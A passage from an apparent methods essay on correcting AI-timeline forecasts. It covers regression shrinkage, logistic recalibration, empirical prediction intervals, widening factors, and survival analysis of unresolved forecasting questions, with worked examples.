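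Researchers can estimate the reliability ratio by measuring some subjects twice, then divide the observed slope by it. The corrected slope is less precise. In Berglund's example, which relates insulin sensitivity to fasting insulin, the correction changes the slope from −0.43 to −0.57. If only 2 percent of the participants are measured twice, the 95 percent interval widens from (−0.47, −0.39) to (−0.78, −0.36). A forecasting site could get a rough equivalent of a second measurement by splitting its crowd at random and comparing the medians of the two halves.

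The division is valid only if errors in the two variables are unrelated. They are related when we measure progress from a wrong starting score, as with Cybench in the AI Digest survey, because the same mistake enters both the forecast rise and the actual rise. This shared error pulls the slope towards 1.

The flattening shouldn't always be undone. If a new forecast is as noisy as the old ones and comes from the same population, the flattened slope gives the better prediction, because it discounts the new forecast for its own noise. But the discount should pull the forecast towards the average of similar forecasts. If AGI forecasts average 15 years, noise is more likely to have shortened a ten-year forecast than lengthened it, so the discount should lengthen it. A line fitted to near-term questions instead pulls it towards their average of three years.

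### Pulling a forecast towards a reference class

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, made the choice of that average an explicit step. The two psychologists had found that people's predictions are too extreme. An editor who likes a manuscript better than 95 percent of others predicts sales in the top 5 percent, although first impressions are a poor guide to sales. They proposed that an expert should:

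1. choose a reference class of similar cases
2. find or estimate the distribution of outcomes in that class
3. make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand
4. assess how well such estimates predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ
5. move the estimate towards the class average

The last step uses the formula:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes they could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this to a rough correlation, ρ, of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. They suggest calculating ρ from records of past predictions where these exist.

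This procedure is close to a Mincer–Zarnowitz correction. The regression slope b is the correlation ρ multiplied by the spread of the outcomes and divided by the spread of the forecasts. If people make predictions as extreme as their impressions, the two spreads are about equal and b is about ρ. The procedure also gives a range, equal to the range for the whole class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.4, which is moderately informative judgement, the range for one book is only 8 percent narrower than the range for all similar books.

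For AGI, the result depends heavily on the reference class. Suppose ρ is 0.6 and we apply the formula to logarithms of waiting times. If the class is near-term AI questions with an average wait of three years, the example forecast's median falls from 10 years to 6.2. The commenter on Lifland's retrospective who tallied past technical challenges found a median of about 35 years. With that as the class average, the same forecast rises to 16.5 years. An ordinary regression on resolved AI questions uses the near-term class by default, so no one has to justify choosing it.

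Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that some problems, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, have hardly any reference class. They suggested that redefining the quantity can help. For example, development projects in different technologies have little in common in cost, but their percentage cost overruns may be comparable. Similarly, the time ratio, which is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, can be comparable for AI milestones as different as a mathematics score and an automated coder. That is a reason to measure errors as ratios, but it doesn't show that AGI belongs to the same reference class. Kahneman and Tversky also cautioned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

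### Recalibrating probabilities

For yes/no forecasts, a straight line could produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Logistic recalibration avoids this by using log-odds:

logit(p*) = a + b × logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and p* the corrected one. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to the statistician David Cox in 1958. The forecaster estimates a and b by logistic regression, using the log-odds of past forecasts to predict whether each event happened. A positive a raises every probability. When a is zero, a slope b below 1 moves probabilities towards 50 percent, and a slope above 1 moves them away from it.

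Doctors need such corrections because a risk formula can fail in a new population. Mishra and colleagues applied the method to a US heart disease risk calculator that overestimates risk, which can lead to unnecessary treatment. They advise looking for the cause of the error before correcting it, and warn that more flexible curves can overfit the data.

Prieto fitted a logistic slope to the 23 yes/no questions in the Metaculus AI series of late 2019 and early 2020 and reported its inverse. A value above 1 means that the probabilities were too extreme, and a value below 1 that they were too cautious. The estimate was 0.483, with a 95 percent bootstrap interval from 0.145 to 1.001, calculated by refitting the model to many random resamples of the questions.

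An inverse slope of 0.483 is equivalent to a slope of 2.07. Applying that slope to the example forecast, with no intercept, would lower the chance of AGI within five years from 24 percent to 8 percent and raise the chance within 20 years from 76 percent to 92 percent. The 10th and 90th percentiles would move from 2.8 and 36 years to 5.2 and 19 years. The five-year chance would stay at 24 percent at one end of Prieto's interval and fall to 0.04 percent at the other.

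The fit is therefore weak evidence that this crowd should have given more extreme probabilities on short yes/no questions. The interval just includes 1, the value for forecasts that need no change. Small samples also tend to exaggerate logistic slopes. In the extreme case, if every event with a probability above 50 percent happens and none below it do, the best-fitting slope is infinite. The fit doesn't show whether AI progress was faster or slower than forecast, because Prieto reports no intercept, though a separate check found no bias. The fit is also a poor basis for narrowing an AGI distribution, for the same reason as Metaculus's sharpening rule.

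Slopes estimated from much larger samples don't always transfer either. Developers of AI forecasting systems use the same formula under the name Platt scaling, and according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, it was essential for the best performance. That system's slope was √3, or about 1.73. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried the same slope on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, using 1,587 questions from prediction markets and public datasets. The Brier score worsened by 1.7 percent, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Both systems were language models answering general forecasting questions, so they had much more in common than one-year AI questions have with questions about AGI.

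Repeated forecasts on the same question can also make a recalibration look better than it is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a test that leaves out one forecast at a time, fits the recalibration formula to the rest, and uses it to correct the omitted forecast. Other forecasts on the same question can remain in the fitting data, so the result may be too optimistic. A fair test of a correction to AI timelines would leave out all forecasts of the same milestone together.

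The same work uses a version of the formula with one slope for all questions and a separate adjustment to the intercept for each source. AI forecasters could use it to raise probabilities on benchmark questions and lower them on computing power questions, since forecasts on the two topics erred in opposite directions in the larger Metaculus tournament. Each extra intercept needs its own data. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) describes a forecasting system that shrinks each subgroup's fit towards the pooled one, giving the fit for a subgroup of n questions a weight of n ÷ (n + 50). Under that rule, the fit for a group of 23 questions would get a weight of 32 percent.

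## Building intervals from past forecast errors

A regression gives a range for a corrected forecast by assuming that errors scatter evenly around a straight line. A forecaster can instead build the range from how far earlier forecasts missed, assuming that the next one will miss by similar amounts. Statisticians call this range an empirical prediction interval. Unlike scaling, this method can widen a forecast that is too narrow.

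### The method

W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman proposed the method in 1971 and tried it on monthly counts of business telephone lines, as Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes. It has five steps:

1. Fit a forecasting method to the early part of a record and forecast the later part.
2. Add one observation to the early part, fit the method again and make new forecasts. Repeat until the record runs out.
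3. Compare the forecasts with what happened, and group the errors by horizon, meaning how far ahead each forecast looked.
4. For a new forecast, take the past errors at the same horizon and find their quantiles. An 80 percent interval needs the 10th and 90th percentiles.
5. Add those two errors to the new forecast.

Refitting was laborious in the 1970s, and Gardner (1988) wrote that the procedure was so tedious that nobody appeared to have reported using it since 1971. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) report in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* that forecasters now apply the idea to inflation, commodity prices and the cone around a hurricane's predicted track. People who publish their forecasts can skip the first two steps, because they made their old forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

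A model fits the data used to build it better than it predicts new data. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling distributions of post-sample forecasting errors*, found large differences between fitting errors and forecasting errors. In one of Chatfield's examples, neural networks forecasting airline data had errors about twice as large on new data as on the data used to fit them. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* tested standard intervals on 1,001 data series. About the expected share of observations fell outside the intervals during fitting, but far more did during forecasting.

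### Four versions

For waiting times, it makes sense to use log errors, so the last step multiplies the forecast instead of adding to it:

limit at percentile p = forecast wait × e^(q_p)

Here q_p is the p-th percentile of the past log errors. If past milestones usually came early, most of the log errors are negative and the whole interval moves earlier, so this uncentred version corrects bias as well as width. The centred version first subtracts the median log error from every q_p, which keeps the forecast's median unchanged and adjusts only the width.

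In either version, the forecaster can use the raw quantiles or fit a normal curve to the log errors and read the limits from the curve. Raw quantiles preserve any skew in the errors, and Williams and Goodman used them because their telephone errors were skewed. A fitted curve can give limits beyond the worst error on record, unlike raw quantiles. Taking logarithms removes some of the skew, and Chatfield notes that a 95 percent interval for the logarithm of a quantity is still a 95 percent interval after conversion back to the original units.

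This method can be tried on the six benchmark and revenue errors from the AI Digest survey. If progress was steady, their time ratios run from 0.57 for Cybench to 1.27 for SWE-Bench Verified. The six sorted errors have five gaps between them and an open range at each end. If a new error is equally likely to fall in any of these seven places, it has a 5 in 7 chance, or 71 percent, of landing between the smallest and the largest. The next table applies these new calculations to the example forecast's median of 10 years.

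| 71 percent interval | Lower limit | Median | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw quantiles, uncentred | 5.7 years | 8.3 years | 12.7 years |
| Raw quantiles, centred | 6.9 years | 10 years | 15.3 years |
| Normal curve, uncentred | 6.1 years | 8.3 years | 11.4 years |
| Normal curve, centred | 7.3 years | 10 years | 13.7 years |
| The example forecast's own interval | 3.4 years | 10 years | 29 years |

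All four intervals are much narrower than the forecast's own interval. Using one of them would mean treating the date of AGI as proportionally about as predictable as test scores a year ahead. The mistake is in the fourth step, which requires errors from forecasts that looked as far ahead as the new one. The six errors also come from a single year, so they are less varied than errors from six different years would be.

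### When past errors beat a model

Forecasters most often derive a prediction interval from the forecasting model, assuming that the model is correct. Chatfield describes a study of ten economic models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. Their intervals differed widely, and none contained the actual price. Analysts normally count only the uncertainty about the future given the chosen model, which was only about 20 percent of the real uncertainty in this study. Much of the rest was uncertainty about which model to use.

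AI timeline models carry the same risk. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 model assigned a low probability to the research speed-up that the group estimated three months later.

Lee and Scholtes (2013) proved in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* that if the process behind the data is stationary (its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time), intervals built from past errors approach the right coverage as the record grows, even when the forecasting model is wrong. A biased model's errors are off-centre, which shifts the interval to correct the bias, and a poor model's errors are large, which widens the interval.

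In the simulations, each record had 120 observations, and coverage was the share of new outcomes that fell inside the 80 percent intervals. The forecasting model used the latest 30 observations each time, which left 90 past errors for forecasts one step ahead. In the table, a shock is a random disturbance to the series, and coverage should be 80 percent.

| Situation | Steps ahead | Model-based interval | Normal curve fitted to past errors | Raw quantiles of past errors |
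|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right model, normal errors | 1 | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| Right model, skewed errors | 1 | 89% | 87% | 78% |
| Model biased by one standard deviation | 1 | 59% | 79% | 78% |
| Shocks fade, but the model treats them as permanent | 10 | 92% | 77% | 76% |
| Shocks are permanent, but the model expects them to fade | 10 | 67% | 73% | 71% |

Past errors help most when the model is biased or is wrong about whether shocks fade or last. They offer no advantage when the model is right and its errors are normally distributed. Economists have argued for decades about whether shocks to inflation-adjusted exchange rates fade or last, so Lee and Scholtes also tested nine of these series. Coverage of the intervals from past errors stayed close to 80 percent whichever model they used, while coverage of the model-based intervals depended heavily on the choice of model and varied between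 countries.

The method also works for forecasts made by judgement, which have no formula. This is its main attraction for AGI forecasts, since survey respondents and forecasting crowds give dates without a model that anyone could inspect.

The conditions for building intervals from past errors are hard to meet in AI forecasting. Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for forecasts up to ten steps ahead, and no AI forecaster has a comparable record of forecasting the same quantity. The data should also be stationary, which is doubtful for AI if the technology has begun to speed up its own development. The interval's width reflects average past conditions, so it does not widen in turbulent years.

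### US energy projections

Kaack and colleagues tested the method on energy forecasts, which are closer to AI timeline forecasts because they are few, have long horizons and describe a changing system. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook* gives a central projection, called the reference case, and several alternative scenarios, but no probabilities. The study covered 18 quantities, including oil, gas, coal and electricity prices, fuel production and energy use.

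The outlooks ran from 1982 to 2016 and the outcomes from 1985 to 2015. Kaack and colleagues estimated the intervals from the years up to 2002, then tested them on the outlooks from 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009. They kept the errors for each horizon separate, up to 12 years ahead, and ranked the methods on horizons of two to nine years. They used log errors for prices and percentage errors for everything else.

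They compared four ways of putting a distribution around the official projection:

- the raw distribution of past errors, uncentred
- the same distribution, centred on the projection
- a normal curve centred on the projection, with the standard deviation of past errors
- a normal curve centred on the projection, with a standard deviation taken from how much the quantity itself had changed over the same number of years

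The last of these needs no forecasting record. The study compared the methods using CRPS, the score Metaculus used for its continuous questions. For a forecast without a range, CRPS equals the absolute error, so the study could score the official projection on the same scale.

The normal curve fitted to past errors did best for nine of the 18 quantities and came first or second for 14. The centred raw distribution did best for four, the normal curve based on historical changes for three, and the uncentred raw distribution for two. A normal curve can do better than the raw distribution of past errors because, with around 30 errors or fewer at each horizon, many details of the raw distribution are probably due to chance and won't recur.

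The official scenarios did much worse. On average, only 14 percent of outcomes fell between the lowest and highest scenarios. The normal curve fitted to past errors scored significantly better than the scenarios for every quantity, while the uncentred raw distribution did so for only six.

This comparison is a little unfair to the Energy Information Administration, which never said how often outcomes should fall within the range of its scenarios. Most scenarios change only one or a few assumptions, so they stay close to the reference case. Kaack and colleagues therefore also tried a more generous comparison, using a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the distance from the reference case to the farthest scenario. The best method for each quantity still performed significantly better than that distribution, except for petroleum consumption.

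The significance tests are weaker than they appear because they used 11 outcomes per quantity at the two-year horizon and only five at nine years, and treated them as independent even though errors on successive outlooks were correlated. The 14 percent coverage is harder to dismiss.

Moving the reference case by the median past error to correct its bias usually made it less accurate. The correction helped for only two of the 18 quantities, coal production and household energy use. For ten of the 18, assuming no change from the latest value was more accurate than the reference case. A bias correction can fail when the errors change direction. For example, the outlooks overestimated coal prices for many years and then underestimated them, so a correction learned in the first period would have made the second period's errors worse.

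The reference case also assumes that current laws stay in force, so some of its errors come from new policies. An interval built from these errors describes what may actually happen, including policy changes. The AI Futures Project's dates assume the fastest feasible development, so an interval built around them with this method would likewise include the risk of government slowdowns.

In a master's thesis, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, Agovic (2026) extended the work to short horizons, using 245 monthly reports from the same agency to build intervals for 17 quantities up to 24 months ahead. The uncentred raw distribution had the best score, or tied for it, on 16 of the 17, partly because energy prices sometimes jump, which gives the errors a long tail on one side that a normal curve misses.

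But the scores seem to come from the same years that supplied the errors, and raw quantiles always fit their own data well. Kaack and colleagues used separate years, so their ranking is better evidence about new forecasts. Agovic also found that some errors changed direction. Forecasts of US oil production a year ahead were 8.7 percent too high on average before August 2008 and 3.1 percent too low afterwards. Over the whole period, they looked almost unbiased.

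The energy results support using a centred interval for AGI, because the direction of AI forecasters' errors has also varied between periods and subjects. An uncentred interval is easier to defend when the cause of the bias is known and still present. Giving recent errors more weight is a possible compromise. Kaack and colleagues tried weighting errors by how relevant they seemed to current conditions, but this improved the raw distribution only in some cases. They thought it might work better with more data.

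### Ten-year errors take ten years

To build a proper interval for the example forecast, we would need errors from forecasts of milestones about ten years away. Those forecasts would have to date from 2016 or earlier. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers is one of the few large sets available, but we can check only its forecasts about narrow tasks. Some errors also take longer than the forecast period to measure, since if a milestone forecast to take ten years takes 25, we won't know the error until year 25.

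One shortcut is to measure errors at one year and enlarge them for longer horizons. The best-known formula multiplies the variance by the number of years, so the standard deviation at ten years is 3.2 times the one at one year. Chatfield warns against this formula, which is correct only for a random walk, a series whose steps are independent of one another.

In the standard deviations that Kaack and colleagues published, errors grew 2.9-fold for oil production, 3.6-fold for gas prices, 4.3-fold for oil prices and 6-fold for petroleum consumption between one-year and ten-year forecasts. For petroleum consumption, the formula would have made the ten-year interval about half as wide as it should have been.

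Time ratios automatically account for some of this growth, but the typical ratio may change with the horizon. We can only check whether it does using long-range forecasts whose target dates have passed.

Small samples limit the interval further. The argument about gaps applies to any number of errors. With n past errors there are n + 1 gaps, two of them beyond the ends, so the widest interval that raw quantiles can give has this coverage:

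highest coverage = (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Seven of Metaculus's AI date questions had resolved by the time of the 2021 review. An interval built from seven past errors can have at most 75 percent coverage (6 ÷ 8). An 80 percent interval needs at least nine errors, and a 90 percent interval needs at least 19.

Conformal prediction, a more recent family of methods, uses the same counting argument. Kath and Ziel (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Interval Estimations*, apply it to electricity prices. They split the data at random, fit a forecasting model to one part, and use the other part to measure its errors. They then ignore the sign of the errors and rank them by size. The half-width of the interval is the smallest error λ that satisfies:

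(number of errors smaller than λ + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≥ desired coverage

The small example has three errors and a desired coverage of 70 percent. The left side is 3 ÷ 4 (75 percent) for the largest error and 2 ÷ 4 (50 percent) for the next largest, so only the largest qualifies. Because the interval extends equally far in both directions, only an error larger than all the earlier ones can fall outside it. This limits coverage to n ÷ (n + 1), which is 87.5 percent for seven errors. The gain comes from assuming that misses are equally likely to be early or late, so it does not help when forecasts are biased.

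Conformal prediction guarantees its coverage without assuming that errors are normally distributed or that the model is correct. It does require the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new error could just as well have been any of the old ones. Kath and Ziel advise against the method when a series has strong structural breaks. The error on an AGI date is not exchangeable with errors on next year's benchmark scores, so the guarantee would not extend to AGI forecasts, however much near-term data were collected.

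A normal curve fitted to seven errors can give a 90 percent or even a 99 percent interval, but the tails of that interval come from the assumed shape of the curve. With the usual small-sample correction, a 90 percent interval extends 2.08 standard deviations each way instead of 1.64. Granger, whom Chatfield cites, suggested publishing 50 percent intervals, which depend less on outliers and on assumptions about tails. Chatfield thought it undesirable to give users a range with only an even chance of being right. For AGI, though, a 50 percent range may be the most that the record of past errors can support.

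### How much wider?

Nobody has the ten-year errors, so a forecaster might use near-term questions only to estimate the degree of overconfidence. If outcomes have scattered twice as widely as forecasters' stated ranges implied, the forecaster doubles the log standard deviation of the AGI forecast. This method makes the assumption, also unproven, that people are overconfident by the same factor at every horizon, but it doesn't assume that AGI is as predictable as a test score.

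The 2021 review of Metaculus gives a count to work with, since only two of its 16 numerical outcomes fell inside the forecasts' middle 50 percent. The conversion to a widening factor is a new calculation and assumes normal curves centred in the right place:

1. The middle 50 percent of a normal curve extends 0.674 standard deviations on each side of the centre.
2. Two out of 16 is 12.5 percent. The middle 12.5 percent of a normal curve extends only 0.157 standard deviations on each side.
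3. The forecasters' interval was therefore 0.674 of their stated standard deviation but only 0.157 of the true one. The true standard deviation was 0.674 ÷ 0.157, or about 4.3 times the stated one.

Sixteen questions are too few to estimate this factor with any precision. If the questions are independent, the 95 percent binomial interval for the true share of outcomes inside the range is 1.6 to 38 percent, which corresponds to widening factors of 35 and 1.35. Correlated errors would make this interval even wider.

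The table applies the low end and the central estimate to the example forecast.

| Widening factor | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 years | 10 years | 36 years | 5% | 24% | 76% | 95% |
| 1.35 | 1.8 years | 10 years | 56 years | 12% | 30% | 70% | 88% |
| 4.3 | 2 weeks | 10 years | 2,500 years | 35% | 44% | 56% | 65% |

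Widening again leaves the median in place and moves probability towards both ends. Even the smallest factor raises the chance of AGI within two years from 5 percent to 12 percent, and the chance that it takes more than 50 years also rises by 7 percentage points. Someone preparing for AGI in the next two years and someone planning a pension would both have to give more weight to the unlikely outcome that concerns them.

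The central estimate gives an absurd forecast, with a 10 percent chance of AGI within two weeks and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 2,500 years. At a factor of 35, the chance of AGI within two years would be 48 percent. Neither result is a usable forecast, because the count only covers whether outcomes fell inside the middle 50 percent of the forecasts, and the calculation extends it to the far tails by assuming a normal curve. The count would be the same if most outcomes had landed just outside the middle 50 percent, and then much less widening would be enough.

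Measuring how far each outcome missed would use the data better, and the published quartiles make this possible for the two Metaculus benchmark questions on 2025. The SWE-bench Verified outcome of 80.9 percent was 13.3 points below the median, while the forecast's lower quartile was only 3.7 points below it. Assuming a normal curve, the SWE-bench Verified outcome missed by 2.4 standard deviations and the FrontierMath outcome by 1.2. The estimated widening factor is the root mean square of the two misses, 1.9. Its 95 percent interval runs from 1.0 to 12, again assuming independence.

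The sizes of two forecast errors thus give a tighter upper bound on the factor than 16 records of whether the outcome fell inside or outside the interval. These two errors are still poor evidence about AGI. Both outcomes fell below the median forecast, so some of the apparent overconfidence may be bias, and both forecasts came from small crowds.

How much to widen a forecast also depends on how wide it already is. Ord's 80 percent interval for transformative AI, from 3 to 100 years, corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 1.37 if the distribution is lognormal. That is almost exactly the width of the example forecast after widening by a factor of 1.35. Widening Ord's interval by the same factor would extend it to 1.6 to 185 years.

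## How unresolved questions bias the correction

Scaling, regression and empirical intervals all use data from questions that have resolved. A question about a date resolves when the event happens, so events that happen early enter the record first. Questions about later events are still open, and we know only that those events have not happened yet. Statisticians call these observations censored, and leaving them out can make good forecasts look badly wrong.

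### Perfect forecasts that look too late

Suppose forecasters apply the example forecast, with its median of 10 years, to many independent milestones, and every probability in it is exactly right. Five years later, someone measures the errors for only the milestones that have happened.

By then, 24 percent of the forecast events have happened. The median event among these is at the 12th percentile of the whole set and took 3.1 years, so the median time ratio is 0.31. Scaling by that ratio would cut every waiting time by about two-thirds and move a new ten-year AGI forecast to 3.1 years, even though the forecasts need no correction.

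Collecting more questions doesn't remove the bias. A ten-year forecast that resolves within five years has a time ratio of at most 0.5, however good the forecaster is, so even a million such questions would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.31. The bias shrinks as the questions age, as these calculations for the same perfect forecasts show.

| Time since the forecasts | Share resolved | Median time ratio of resolved questions | Log standard deviation of their errors |
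|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 5 years | 24% | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 10 years | 50% | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 20 years | 76% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 50 years | 95% | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| All resolved | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Real records mix old and new questions. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate incubation periods during an outbreak, because people infected last week appear in the data only if they fell ill quickly. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains that the resulting underestimate is largest while the epidemic is growing, since recent infections then make up more of the data. Growing interest in AI forecasting would have the same effect. If people had written questions like the example at a steady rate over the past ten years, the median time ratio of the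 resolved ones would be 0.36, compared with 0.20 if the number written had doubled every year.

### Flattened lines and narrow intervals

Leaving out milestones that haven't arrived yet also distorts a regression of actual waits on forecast waits. For example, if perfectly calibrated forecasts with medians of 1, 3, 10 and 30 years, all with a log standard deviation of 1, are checked after five years, the milestones that have resolved will have taken a median of 0.9, 2.0, 3.1 and 3.7 years. The forecast medians differ by a factor of 30 but the median recorded waits by only a factor of four, so the slope on a logarithmic scale averages about 0.4 instead of 1. The slope is low only because no recorded wait can exceed five years.

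An interval built from resolved questions is too narrow as well as too early. After five years, the middle 80 percent of the resolved time ratios runs from 0.14 to 0.46. For a new ten-year forecast, these ratios give an interval of 1.4 to 4.6 years, which would contain the outcome only 20 percent of the time. Centring the interval on the forecast's own median gives 4.5 to 15 years and raises the coverage to 44 percent, still far below the intended 80. A forecaster who used resolved date questions to check for overconfidence could therefore narrow a forecast that was already the right width.

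### Counting every question

The easiest repair is to add up every forecast's probability that its event would have happened by today, including forecasts on open questions, and compare the total with the number of events that have happened. In the example, forecasters expect 24 of every 100 events to happen within five years and 24 do, so the forecasts pass this check.

Dillon made this comparison for the 41 Metaculus date questions in 2021. Six of the seven resolved questions had come early, five of them before the forecast's 25th percentile. On their own, these results suggest that forecasters expected much slower AI progress than occurred, but the full set looks different. The expected counts below are new calculations from the limits of Dillon's probability bands.

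| Forecast probability of resolving by then | Questions | Expected to resolve | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 2 |

The 30 questions in the lowest band provide little evidence, because Dillon had only the forecasts' quartiles and couldn't tell a 1 percent chance from a 20 percent one. The forecasts for the other 11 implied that between 5.75 and 8.5 events would happen, and four did. If the questions were independent, four or fewer would happen about 3 percent of the time with each probability in the middle of its band, and 20 percent of the time with each at the bottom. This is weak evidence that forecasters expected events too soon, whereas the seven resolved questions suggest the opposite.

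The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers is a second case. Levermore (2023) reviewed it for Rethink Priorities and found that the number of tasks achieved roughly matched the forecasts. The ten achieved tasks alone would have suggested a large error, because six of them had a median forecast of ten years and so had time ratios of at most 0.65.

Counting events discards their timing, so an event that came after one month counts the same as one that came yesterday.

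### Survival analysis

Medical researchers want to use the dates of the deaths in a study and also the fact that some patients are still alive. The standard method comes from a 1958 paper by Kaplan and Meier, *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. Each time an event occurs, we calculate what share of the cases still under observation got past that point without one, then multiply these shares together:

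share lasting beyond t = product, over events up to t, of (1 − events ÷ cases still under observation)

A censored case counts among those under observation until the moment it drops out, and from then on it has no effect.

Kaplan and Meier show what happens without this step. A laboratory tests 100 items for two years, and 15 survive. It tests another 1,000 for only one year, and 250 are still working when the observations end. Dropping those 250 leaves 850 items, of which 15 lasted two years. That is a survival rate of 1.8 percent, which they call "an absurd result". The proper estimate is 12.7 percent, which is the one-year survival rate of all 1,100 items (25.5 percent) multiplied by the share of the first batch's one-year survivors that lasted another year (50 percent).

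For timeline forecasts, the time ratio can be treated as the lifetime. The next table applies the method to eight invented questions, all asked six years ago. For an open question, six years divided by the forecast wait is a lower limit on the ratio.

| Forecast wait | Result | Time ratio | Questions under observation | Estimated share with a higher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Came after 1.5 years | 0.3 | 8 | 7/8 = 88% |
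| 4 years | Came after 2 years | 0.5 | 7 | 88% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 10 years | Open | Above 0.6 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 years | Came after 4 years | 0.8 | 5 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 6 years | Open | Above 1.0 | 4 | 60% |
| 4 years | Came after 4.8 years | 1.2 | 3 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |
| 4 years | Open | Above 1.5 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 years | Open | Above 2.0 | 1 | 40% |

The four resolved questions alone have a median time ratio of 0.65, which would shorten a ten-year forecast to 6.5 years. Including the open questions raises the estimated median to 1.2, which would instead lengthen the same forecast to 12 years.

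The curve stops at 2.0, the largest ratio anyone has observed. We know that an estimated 40 percent of the ratios lie above 1.2, but nothing about how far above. To go further we have to assume a shape, such as the lognormal. We then look for the median and log standard deviation that make the whole record most probable, using a censored likelihood:

- A resolved question contributes the probability density at its time ratio, (1/σ) × φ((x − μ)/σ).
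- An open question contributes its probability of lasting this long, 1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ).

Here x is the logarithm of the time ratio, or of its lower limit if the question is still open. μ is the average log error, σ is the standard deviation of the log errors, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ is the area under that curve to the left of a given point. Multiplying the eight contributions gives the likelihood, and a computer can search for the μ and σ that maximise it.

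| Lognormal fit | Median time ratio | Log standard deviation | A ten-year forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four resolved questions | 0.62 | 0.52 | 6.2 years |
| All eight questions | 1.25 | 0.92 | 12.5 years |

The three-year question, still open after six years, shows why the fits differ so much. It had a 1 percent chance of staying open this long under the first fit and about a 30 percent chance under the second. The second fit is still very uncertain, with a rough 90 percent interval for the median ratio from 0.65 to 2.4, so these eight questions don't justify a correction in either direction.

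A record that contains only resolved questions, such as a list of famous AI milestones, has no open questions to include in the likelihood. Charniga and colleagues describe an adjustment for this case, which divides the density of each observed delay by the probability that the delay would be short enough to observe. A record can also omit milestones that were reached early, as happens when a website imports old forecasts only for milestones that are still open. The adjustment then divides each milestone's likelihood by the probability that it would still be open at the time of import. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) gives the resulting likelihood. Both adjustments depend on the assumed shape of the delay distribution.

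All these methods need the reason for censoring to be unrelated to the waiting time, an assumption that Kaplan and Meier say "deserves careful scrutiny". In the invented record, the ten-year question drops out at a ratio of 0.6 and the six-year one at 1.0, so the curve above 1.0 is based only on forecasts of three and four years. The method therefore can't detect whether long forecasts overrun more or less often than short ones. This matters for AGI because the forecasts that need correcting are the long ones.

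### Scoring a forecast before its event happens

The censored likelihood can also serve as a score for comparing forecasts. A forecast's score is the logarithm of its density if the event has happened, and the logarithm of its survival probability if it hasn't. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu et al., 2021) proves that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, provided the censoring is independent of the event.

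When we apply the rule to the perfect forecasts from the start of this section, scaling them by 0.31 raises their average score on the resolved questions by 0.82. It lowers their average score on the open questions by 0.86, because the scaled forecasts give those questions a 32 percent chance of staying open for five years, instead of 76 percent. There are about three open questions for every resolved one, so scaling lowers the overall average score by 0.45.

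One adaptation of CRPS penalizes a forecast on an open question only for the probability it placed before the check date. Rindt and colleagues point out that when the check date is fixed, a forecaster gets the best expected score by claiming the event is certain to happen by then. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by cutting off the forecast in the same way as the data before scoring it. For a fixed check date, the resulting version of CRPS ignores everything after that date, for both resolved and open questions.

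No score can test the part of a forecast that lies beyond the observations, as Jonkers and colleagues also show. A second forecaster might agree with the example forecast for the first five years but think that AGI will never come if it hasn't come by then. After five years the two forecasts would have identical scores, although the example forecast has a median of ten years and the second has no median.

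Outcome percentiles can include open questions too. After five years, an open question with the example forecast must end up above the 24th percentile. The method in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) spreads the question evenly over the remaining range, so each full tenth of the chart above that point gets about 13 percent of it. But the method spreads a question opened yesterday over the whole chart, so a record consisting mostly of new questions will look well calibrated even if the few resolved forecasts were terrible.

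### Waiting for the closing date

A third repair is to score only questions whose closing dates have passed. A question such as "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve "yes" in 2026 but can't resolve "no" until the deadline, so every early resolution is a "yes". Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 such questions with a perfect forecaster. The forecast probabilities appeared too low at every check except the last, and the bias disappeared then because all the deadlines had passed.

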